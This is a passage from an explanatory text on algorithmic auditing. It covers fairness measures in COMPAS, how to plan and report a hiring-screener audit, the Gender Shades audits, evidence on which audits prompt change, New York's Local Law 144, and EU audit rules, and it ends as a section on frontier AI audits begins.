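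Both measures also depend on the data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the journalists assembled their two-year dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. A deeper problem is that the data record arrests, not crimes. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and neither side's measure would show this.

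COMPAS also treated groups less evenly than its defenders' measure suggests. ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women. A judge who interpreted a score the same way for men and women would have overestimated women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Choosing the measure in advance

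When base rates differ, an auditor knows before collecting any data that an imperfect system will fail at least one of these measures. The auditor should therefore name the main measure in the plan, explain the choice, and publish the results for the others as well.

Auditors should choose a measure based on how people use the system. If a high score keeps someone in jail, the false positive rate is especially important, because it measures how often people who would not have reoffended face that risk. If officials use scores to offer counselling or other help, as they do with some tools, a false negative may be the more serious mistake. Calibration matters whenever a person reads the score and acts on it, since a score that means different things for different groups misleads that person. If several measures are relevant, the auditor has to say how much of one is worth giving up for another.

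The plan should also specify the cutoff and the definition of the outcome. Some critics thought ProPublica should have counted only scores above 7 as predictions of reoffending. ProPublica had checked this itself and found that the error rates were also unequal at the higher cutoff, so the choice made little difference to the conclusion. Reporting such a check makes it harder to object that the cutoff produced the result.

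The choice is easier for the auditor of the résumé screener because the two sets of résumés are equivalent apart from the names. The groups therefore have equal base rates by design, and a fair screener can advance them at equal rates without making its decisions less reliable for either group. An employer that audits its real applicants can't assume equal base rates, and may have to choose between equal advancement rates and more reliable decisions.

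## Reporting the findings, and what follows

The auditor has good evidence that the résumé screener disadvantages group B. Applicants, the employer and regulators will learn of this mainly through the auditor's report, so the report has to let them check the work.

### What goes in the report

| Item | In the screener's report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | The version in use during the test, with one employer's settings, for customer-service jobs | The result may not hold for another version or employer |
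| Dates | When the auditor sent each application and received each decision | The vendor may have updated the software |
| Hypothesis | The screener advances equivalent résumés from both groups at the same rate | Readers can see that the question came before the answer |
| Standard | The four-fifths rule, and the reasons for using it | Some readers may prefer a stricter standard |
| Method | 400 résumés per group, with names assigned at random; the significance test named in the plan | Others can repeat the test |
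| Data | A file with every résumé, name and decision | Others can redo the arithmetic |
| Result and uncertainty | 30% of group A and 22.5% of group B advanced; impact ratio 0.75, 95% interval 0.59 to 0.95 | Readers can judge how firm the finding is |
| Limits | The plan called for 536 résumés per group, but the site allowed only 400; the test did not measure whether the screener picks good workers | Readers will not claim more than the data support |
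| Auditee's response | The vendor's reply, in full | The vendor may know of a mistake, or dispute the standard |
| Money and ties | Who paid, and any connection with the vendor or its rivals | Readers can allow for a conflict of interest |

Diakopoulos gives a practical reason for candour in reporting an audit. A company that finds less to criticise in the auditor's method is less able to dispute what the findings mean for it.

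Many people will read only the summary, and a company may quote a single sentence of it, as HireVue did with ORCAA's report. The auditor can therefore put the main limitation in the same sentence as the finding, as in "The screener advanced 22.5% of group B's résumés and 30% of group A's, but the test was too small to show whether this breaches the four-fifths rule."

Conflicts of interest can come from an auditor's tools as well as from money. *Privacy Washing* (2026), a study that searched companies' privacy policies for contradictions, used language models to analyse the policies of companies that make language models. It discloses the conflict and tells readers to keep it in mind for the three companies concerned. It also concedes that its title suggests deliberate misconduct, which the findings do not establish.

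The EDPB checklist states that audits "should always result in a public document", but it also describes an internal report that the company can keep private. The internal report records the problems the auditors found and the fixes they proposed. The public report describes the system, the method and the improvements so far, and specifies how often to repeat the audit and which measures to use.

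Published test results for AI models are rarely this complete. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered 101,955 results from 30 organisations. For 180 combinations of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had published a score. The outsiders' entries included an average of 16.6% of the basic details needed to reproduce the result, and the developers' entries included none. Developers may well have kept these details privately. For 98.2% of all the combinations, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually have no second result to compare.

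Developers could probably disclose more without much harm. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Each report included useful details that the other two lacked.

### Telling the company first

Security researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell the maker privately, give it time to fix the flaw, and then publish their findings. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that companies' own promises and US Justice Department safeguards protect these researchers. Researchers testing AI had much less protection. In March 2024, when leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited much of this testing, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for similar protections.

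The security custom suits some AI audits better than others. Publishing a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon is dangerous until the developer has blocked it. Publishing the screener's results would not help anyone attack it, and each week of delay means more rejections for group B. The main reason to give the screener's vendor notice is that it might spot an error, such as a setting that the employer changed halfway through the test. The 30 days that the auditors gave pymetrics seem ample for this.

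The auditor should finish collecting data and save dated copies before contacting the vendor. Otherwise the vendor could change the screener and then say, truthfully, that it cannot reproduce the result. The auditor should also set a publication date in advance and make clear that the vendor can reply to the findings but has no right to approve the text.

*Privacy Washing* named companies without notifying them first. Its reasons were that both halves of each contradiction came from public documents, that readers needed the company's name to check them, and that the results were not yet validated. It would notify companies once experts had confirmed the contradictions and the study presented them as signs of non-compliance. The first two reasons are good, but the third is odd. An unconfirmed finding is more likely to be wrong, so the company has more reason to see it first.

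### What to leave out, and who decides

Auditors can fairly withhold personal data, working instructions for abusing a system, and genuine trade secrets. They may also hold back some test inputs for a repeat audit, so that the company can't prepare for them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues for protecting both sides' secrets.

Giving different readers different versions of the report also helps. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that the company and an oversight body receive the full version. If a bank uses another company's model, the bank and that company would each get the findings about their own part, without the other's secrets. The public would get a statement of what the evaluators examined, the overall result and the limitations. This works only if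 the oversight body exists and reads the full version.

Readers also need to know where a report omits information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, received non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report, and none of the companies had to approve the text. But according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the published version left out some supporting context without marking each omission. A line such as "METR removed two paragraphs on security here" would do a company very little harm.

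A right to stop publication is much more damaging than a right to remove details. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* accepts that this "exit clause" could persuade more companies to take part, but the clause would also let them suppress bad results. Suppose auditors examine 20 systems and 8 fail. If companies block half of the failures, the public sees 4 failures among 16 reports, a failure rate of 25% instead of 40%. If auditors announced every audit when it began, readers could at least notice that some reports were missing.

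In October 2026, Stan reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they were worried about trade secrets. That concern can justify removing a paragraph from a report, but hardly the entire verdict. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter, though it acknowledges that they take more work than summaries and are more likely to expose sensitive information.

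### The Gender Shades audit

The best-known test of the effects of publicity began with an audit of software that guesses whether a face is male or female. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, owned by the Chinese company Megvii, in April and May 2017. None of the three had published accuracy figures on the existing benchmarks.

Those benchmarks would not have helped much anyway, because lighter-skinned people made up 80% of one collection of photographs and 86% of another. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled 1,270 official portraits of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale that the researchers then divided into lighter and darker halves.

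| Share of faces misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The overall rates don't show how unevenly the errors were distributed. Darker-skinned women were 21% of the people in the photographs but accounted for about 70% of Microsoft's errors. The group included about 270 women, so its rates are uncertain by five or six percentage points either way, far less than the gaps in the table.

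The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have explained the results. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were good and skin types varied. Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. This suggests that image quality doesn't explain the results, although the South African set had only 27 lighter-skinned women. They also caution that skin colour itself may not be the cause, because it may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training data.

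The paper shows why full tables are useful. Buolamwini and Gebru seem to have swapped two labels, and a reader can work this out only because the paper gives the group sizes and all the rates. It labels its accuracy figures "positive predictive value", which for women means the share of faces classified as female that were female. Out of every 100 faces, 44.6 were women, and Microsoft's system classified 89.3% of them correctly, which is 39.8 faces. It also mistook about 1.4 men for women. The positive predictive value is therefore 39.8 ÷ 41.2, or about 96.5%, which the paper prints under "true positive rate". The swap doesn't affect the findings.

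### Named and unnamed companies

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies in August 2018 with the same portraits. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Errors on all faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, IBM and Megvii (named) | 20.8% to 34.7% | Down by 17.7 to 30.4 points | Down by 5.7 to 8.3 points since 2017 |
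| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Given their initial error rates, even the worst of them could have misclassified at most about 17% of darker-skinned women by August 2018, well below the rates for Kairos and Amazon.

Amazon and Kairos can't serve as a control group because nobody measured them in 2017. They may have improved just as much from a worse start. There were also only five companies, and Buolamwini and Gebru did not pick the ones they named in the first audit at random. They chose Microsoft and IBM partly for their market share and large investments in AI, and such companies might have improved their products quickly even without the audit.

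The improvement may also be narrower than it looks, because Buolamwini and Gebru had made the portraits available and a company could have tuned its software to them. Testing all the companies' software on new photographs would have settled this.

Even so, the audit probably had an effect. Within months, the named companies had improved, most of all on the group that the audit had singled out. Microsoft described in a blog post how it had changed its training data and its testing. Amazon and Kairos could have read the same findings and tested their own products, but in 2018 they still had the problem. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that companies respond more to being named in an audit than to learning about a fault in their industry.

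The audit also influenced people who did not want better face analysis. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson and colleagues, 2024) reports that many organisations cited the audit when they later suspended the sale or use of facial recognition.

### Which audits led to change

Few audits have had such visible effects. *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, civil-society groups, law firms, consultancies, companies and governments. It looked for documented consequences of the audits, from press coverage to fines.

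Most of the academic studies had unclear consequences. Academics rarely made specific demands, and only 14% of their abstracts on particular products, models or algorithms mentioned accountability. Journalists had the most impact. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup contributed to a settlement that required Facebook to stop using one of its audience tools for housing advertisements. They also contributed to the end of an algorithm for allocating livers that favoured rich, urban patients. Civil-society groups often succeeded in court. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, obtained an injunction against cuts that an algorithm had made to disability benefits in Idaho.

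Birhane and colleagues concluded that audits have more effect when auditors name a target, say what it should do and address people who can make that happen. These choices seemed to matter more than whether the auditors were insiders or outsiders, or whether they worked before or after a system's release. HireVue, for example, announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, only after a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

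However, the comparison between professions is less fair than it looks, because Birhane and colleagues searched conference proceedings for academic audits, including obscure ones, but picked two prominent newsrooms to represent journalism. Their review would have missed an audit that a small newspaper published and everyone ignored. The advice to be specific is sensible, but nobody has tested it by varying an audit's demands while keeping its findings the same.

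Johnson and colleagues started with 40 campaigns to make organisations give up an algorithm. In 24 of them (60%), the organisation did so in at least one place. The researchers chose cases with plenty of public documentation, so the 60% can't be read as a success rate for such campaigns. Their evidence is better for tracing how organisations come to give up an algorithm.

They describe six phases, which can overlap or repeat: people discover the algorithm or its harm, investigate it, spread the news, argue with the owner, get a decision and deal with what follows. Audits belong to the second phase. Large audits were very effective, but outsiders often could not run them because they could not query the system or did not know what information it used. In Missouri, legal aid groups overcame this by having home-care nurses fill in assessments for 1,200 patients, which let researchers estimate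 how a proposed algorithm would affect the patients' care.

Decisions often came soon after publicity. Oregon's human services department spent four years on an algorithm for screening reports of child abuse and neglect, then decided to drop it two weeks after an Associated Press story. A US senator contacted the department between the story and the decision. Complaints that companies settled in private had less effect. When Colin Madland's tweet about Zoom's treatment of darker skin went viral, Zoom invited him to a call. The call convinced him that the company was serious, but the public never learned what it had promised.

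Most owners who gave up an algorithm did so by choice. Courts could force the unwilling ones, but this took years. In the Idaho case, the claimants' lawyers worked about 2,000 hours and paid more than $40,000 in expert fees.

### How AI companies respond to outside tests

Harvard's Belfer Center has looked for similar evidence about the most capable AI models. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, covers 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The researchers extracted 1,120 findings and narrowed them down:

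- 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might point to a credible safety hazard.
- 179 of these met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.
- For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

A response counted only if the company had publicly described a particular measure, such as a new safeguard, and credited the finding for it. A company that quietly fixed a fault would count as not responding, and so would one that announced a fix without mentioning the evaluators. The 86% is therefore an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, and the true figure could be much lower.

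It is still a fair measure of what outsiders can verify. If a company fixes a fault without announcing it, customers don't know whether the model they use is safe, and evaluators don't know whether to test it again. Publishing a short reply to each serious finding would take little effort and would also show which findings the company rejects and why.

Governments did little more. The researchers found signs that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. They recommend formal rules for access, response, repair and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as food, drugs and transport.

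### From a finding to a remedy

Diakopoulos argues that audits do not guarantee accountability, because they only produce information that others have to understand and use. This is true of most outside auditors, who cannot order anyone to act. It is less true of auditors who can also impose penalties. Britain's data protection regulator can both audit organisations and fine them, and it fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

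Auditors without such powers should work out who can act on the findings before they write the report. For the screener, the best choice is the employer, which can switch the software off the same day. The vendor can repair it for every client but may dispute the finding. A regulator can compel both to act, but slowly, and will want evidence that holds up in court. Rejected applicants may be able to sue, but only if the report states which employer and which months the test covered.

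The auditor should also request specific action in the report, because "address the bias" could mean almost anything. The auditor could ask the employer to stop using the screener for customer-service jobs until it passes a new test, and to have people read the applications it rejected. The second request is easy to forget. Johnson and colleagues found that most organisations left past decisions in place after giving up an algorithm, and they knew of no employer that had screened rejected résumés again. If 10,000 people from group B had applied with résumés like those in the test, about 750 more of them would have advanced under equal treatment.

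Compensation is even rarer. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to each family falsely accused of benefits fraud because of an algorithm. In Arkansas, where another algorithm had cut people's home care, three claimants received $460,000 in a settlement and hundreds of others in a similar position got nothing.

A repaired system is also a new system, so the old audit no longer applies to it. Epic, for example, made software that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. After independent investigators found flaws in it, Epic released a version with different inputs and a different target. The new version may be much better, but the earlier investigations cannot establish that.

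Somebody therefore has to repeat the test, preferably someone who didn't design the repair. Under the EDPB checklist, auditors of algorithms should, unlike financial auditors, propose solutions and monitor them, so they could end up judging their own advice. The new auditor should reuse some of the old résumés to measure the change, and add new ones in case the vendor has tuned the screener to the originals.

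The repeat test also has to be larger. A perfectly fair screener that advances 30% of each group has only about a 54% chance of producing an interval entirely above 0.8 with 400 résumés per group, compared with about 90% with 1,000. An employer that wants to prove its screener is fixed can lift the site's limit on applications.

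## When the law requires an audit

An employer can ignore an outsider's report on its résumé screener, but if the job is in New York City, Local Law 144 requires the employer to have the screener audited every year. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software.

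### Which tools and which auditors

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, classify or recommend people for hiring or promotion. The software must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the DCWP's rule, it does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including a person's judgement.

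The hypothetical screener meets this definition because it rejects people before a recruiter sees them. Many other employers can avoid the audit requirement. An employer that counts the software's score for 40% of a decision and the interview and references for 30% each needs an audit, but it could avoid one without changing the software by counting the interview for 40% and references for 20%.

The law applies to jobs based at least partly in a city office and to remote jobs attached to one. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law exempts software that searches for people who have not applied. The employer or employment agency is responsible for the audit, not the vendor.

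The auditor must be independent, which excludes anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the software, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the reform there. Auditors don't need a licence, and the DCWP doesn't keep a list of approved auditors.

### What the auditor must calculate

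For software that selects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The rule includes an invented example, from which these rows come:

| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.979 |
| Black applicants | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
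| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The last ratio is the only one below 0.8 in the example, and it is based on only 17 people. If the software had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rule does not require a significance test or a confidence interval, either of which would have shown how uncertain this ratio is. The rule lets the auditor leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but the summary must still give the group's size and selection rate.

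For software that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) argues that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The shares are equal, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview. Filippi and colleagues were criticising a test that their employer, Holistic AI, is paid to carry out.

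The auditor has to use records of real applicants if there are enough records. Several employers can pool theirs, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs. The auditor can use any other data, called "test data", only when records are too scarce. The 800 invented résumés would count as test data, so an employer with years of records could not use that experiment to comply. Its audit would have to use the records, which show how real applicants fared rather than whether the name made the difference.

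### Posting, notices and penalties

Before using the software, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website. The summary gives the source of the data, the numbers, rates and ratios for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. At least ten business days in advance, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the software and what the software assesses. Applicants can ask for another kind of assessment, but the employer does not have to provide one.

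The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so using one tool every day for a year could cost about $547,000.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio and requires no action on an audit's results. In the rule's second example, software scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. The employer could post that number and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144, though DCWP points out that other laws still prohibit discrimination.

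### One published audit

In 2024 the auditing company Warden AI published a dashboard of results for Beamery's hiring software. It graded each result green, yellow or red, and every result was green, meaning "clear". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that the audit relied entirely on test data.

Warden AI therefore attested only that the groups in its test data received similar enough results, not that real applicants had. A job seeker also could not learn from the dashboard how a particular employer used the scores, or whether the scores predict good work. Employers set their own cutoffs, so the same software might treat groups evenly at one company and unevenly at another. A green label makes it easy to forget these limits, as did Harver's claim that its audit ensured "fair and unbiased" tools.

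### How many employers posted an audit

Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023 the students searched the websites of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each, along with the employers' LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked what the students had found and asked the employers whether the search had missed anything.

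| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The study cannot show how many employers were breaking the law. Some may not use such software, and others may use it but have decided that it falls outside the definition. An employer may also have an audit that it has not posted, or has posted where nobody can find it. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell an employer that is exempt from one that is ignoring the law.

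A large part of the explanation seems to be that employers were exempt from the law or believed they were. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company that used such software elsewhere had stopped using it for jobs in New York City.

The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell students, so it provides little evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants.

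Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study by Groves and colleagues (2024), *Auditing Work*, people in the auditing industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to post it. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so only because it had stopped using the software.

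Employers with the worst results have the most to gain from not posting them. A rejected applicant could use a posted ratio of 0.7 as evidence in a discrimination case, which might cost the employer far more than the city's penalties.

### What the posted audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit posted between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Each audit covered one tool and, where the report specified it, one job. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which had criticised the law, but they published their data and code so others can check the analysis.

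They found that 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is a share of audits, while the earlier finding of nine low ratios in 386 is a share of ratios, so the two can't be compared directly. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being low, as in the earlier finding, about 41% of full audits would contain at least one low ratio. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women overall. With so many comparisons and some very small groups, part of the 53% is probably due to chance.

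The researchers' findings about the data are more serious:

- **Unknown applicants.** In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Several audits had more applicants with missing information than without.
- **Invented results.** Most reports used real records, but 16% used test data. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which can reveal nothing about the software.
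- **Pooled records.** Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit.
- **Wrong comparisons.** In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1. This is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires.
- **Missing details.** The researchers could not find the date the employer began using the tool in 86% of the audits, although the law requires it. In 62% they could not identify the job.

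To see how much the missing applicants could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have if everyone of unknown race or sex belonged to it:

selected ÷ (applied + unknown) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)

The city's example has 250 unknown applicants. If they were all Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 170 ÷ 640 = 26.6% to 420 ÷ 640 = 65.6%. Dividing by the rate for white applicants, 51.7%, gives an impact ratio between 0.51 and 1.27, instead of the reported 0.84.

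By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. This is a worst case, and the researchers do not expect all the missing people to come from one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The DCWP does not let auditors fill in the missing data by guessing someone's race from a name or address. This protects applicants from wrong guesses, but it means auditors can get the data only if more people volunteer it.

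### Enforcement

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the DCWP checked 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also called the city's hotline with questions about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the DCWP.

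The department had been waiting for complaints and received only two in that period (Hoodline, 2026). This is unsurprising, since rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) concludes that violations are often found only when someone reviews employers systematically. The DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their software.

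When Gerchick and colleagues wrote in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144. The law has not changed in substance, but WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department enforcing it now has a bigger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

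Federal policy is moving the other way. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, warns that the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against hiring practices that disadvantage a group without good reason. Burrows used to chair the federal job-discrimination regulator. Local Law 144 relies on other laws to impose consequences for a bad audit result, so weaker federal enforcement would reduce the legal risk of a low impact ratio. Employers might then post more audits but have less reason to fix the problems found.

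### What the law decides for the auditor

| Step | What Local Law 144 fixes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis and standard | The groups to compare, but no pass mark | Nobody has to examine age, disability or whether the software measures ability |
| Test design | Selection rates, or the share above the median score | The median may be far from the employer's cutoff |
| Data collection | Real applicants' records, if there are enough | Race and sex are often missing, and pooled records can hide one employer's results |
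| Analysis | The impact ratio, with no significance test or interval | Readers cannot easily tell a real gap from chance |
| Public report | A summary on the employer's website | The employer can post it somewhere obscure or replace it |

Fixing the hypothesis in advance prevents an auditor from looking at the results and then picking whichever measure of fairness makes the client look best. It also makes audits cheap. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their auditing firm, Eticas, built to automate the required tests.

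The disadvantage is that the auditor has no duty to investigate a suspicion. An auditor who learns that a screener penalises gaps in employment, which might count against people who have been ill, can complete the required calculations without mentioning it. The rule lets auditors test more than the minimum, but Gerchick and colleagues found that almost every audit covered only the required groups.

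Cen and Alur note that the law does not settle how auditors get access to the software, what further evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. An employer can also restrict the records to certain dates or regions if the summary explains why, so it can still choose favorable data even though the law prevents the auditor from choosing a favorable measure.

The most damaging choice is the employer's decision, before the first step, about whether it needs an audit. An employer that declares itself exempt does no audit, so a better formula would not help its applicants.

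### Yearly audits of large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act is much clearer about who needs an audit. Article 37 applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the Act, including its duties to assess and reduce risks to society, explain its recommendations and give researchers data. Many of these duties concern procedures, so an auditor may spend more time on records and interviews than on testing an algorithm.

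The Act also has stricter independence rules than Local Law 144. An auditor cannot have sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. The company must give the auditor access to data and premises and answer the auditor's questions.

The auditor must then give an opinion, which is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to report how it will make them or explain why it won't. The company must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report, but it can remove confidential information. A New York employer does not have to respond to its audit.

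The first audit reports came out in late 2024, and it is hard to attribute much to them so far. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act, partly because of problems with its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. But it had opened that investigation in December 2023, before any of the reports existed.

The main weakness is that the platform still chooses and pays its auditor, which is the problem Gujarat had to fix. The standard is also vague in places. The Act requires measures against risks to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", but there is no accepted test of whether a platform has done enough about, say, harm to teenagers' mental health. Two competent auditors could give opposite opinions on the same evidence. Local Law 144, by contrast, specifies a precise calculation but doesn't define which results pass or fail.

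### Conformity assessments under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates hiring software as a "high-risk" use of AI. Before selling such a system, the developer must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For hiring software, the developer does this itself, without an outside auditor. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, as well as some products, such as medical devices, that already needed an outside assessment under other EU laws.

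A conformity assessment is therefore usually closer to an internal audit than to the yearly audits in New York or under the Digital Services Act. It covers far more than an impact ratio and takes place before release. But the public sees only a declaration and a database entry, without the evidence behind them.

These duties have not yet taken effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

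### The case for mandates

After 16 interviews with people working under Local Law 144, Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Wright and colleagues go further, saying that nobody can tell whether it has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. Both verdicts on this law are fair, but they are weaker evidence against legal mandates in general.

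Without the law, most employers would have published nothing. The 44 reports are a poor sample of hiring software, but they let outsiders compare tools from 22 vendors and discover the missing data, the random scores and the incorrect ratios. The law also created paid work for auditors. It made at least one company stop using such software for jobs in the city, though this helps applicants only if the company's recruiters are fairer than the software was.

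There are also arguments for some of the gaps. DCWP explains that it set no requirements for test data so that good practice could develop in a fast-changing field. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that regulators commonly let companies decide at first whether a rule applies to them, because inspecting every company would be very expensive. A narrow definition also spares employers from auditing software that hardly affects their decisions.

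Most of the failures come from particular choices that lawmakers could reverse, and Gujarat's reform shows that a failing mandate can be repaired. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, a standard format, preservation of old audits, wider access for auditors, and registration of a valid audit with the regulator before an employer uses the software. They also want auditors to measure how applicants of unknown race or sex fared and to test the cutoffs that employers actually use.

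Registration alone would not catch employers that wrongly consider themselves exempt. A city could require every employer that uses hiring software to file a short declaration of what the software does, how much weight the employer gives its output and, if there is no audit, why not. The regulator could then check a random sample of the claimed exemptions. The declaration would take an honest employer perhaps an hour a year, and people would no longer have to guess why an audit was missing.

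## Outside audits of frontier AI companies

Hiring software makes one kind of decision, so auditors can count the applicants it accepts. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, can be used for many tasks. It may write software for one customer and answer a chemist's questions for the next, and nobody can list everything people will try. Auditors also want to know about different risks, including whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, and whether it might act in ways its developer cannot control. There are few past cases of these to count.

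The hypothesis therefore often comes from the developer, as a claim such as "our safeguards stop the model from giving useful help with weapons". The standard often does too. Many developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers the company watches for, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds one. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by an imaginary developer, has sections on the quality of the company's tests, the effectiveness of its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and who is responsible for each risk. An auditor can turn many lines of such a document into yes-or-no questions, but a company can easily meet its own framework if the framework promises little.

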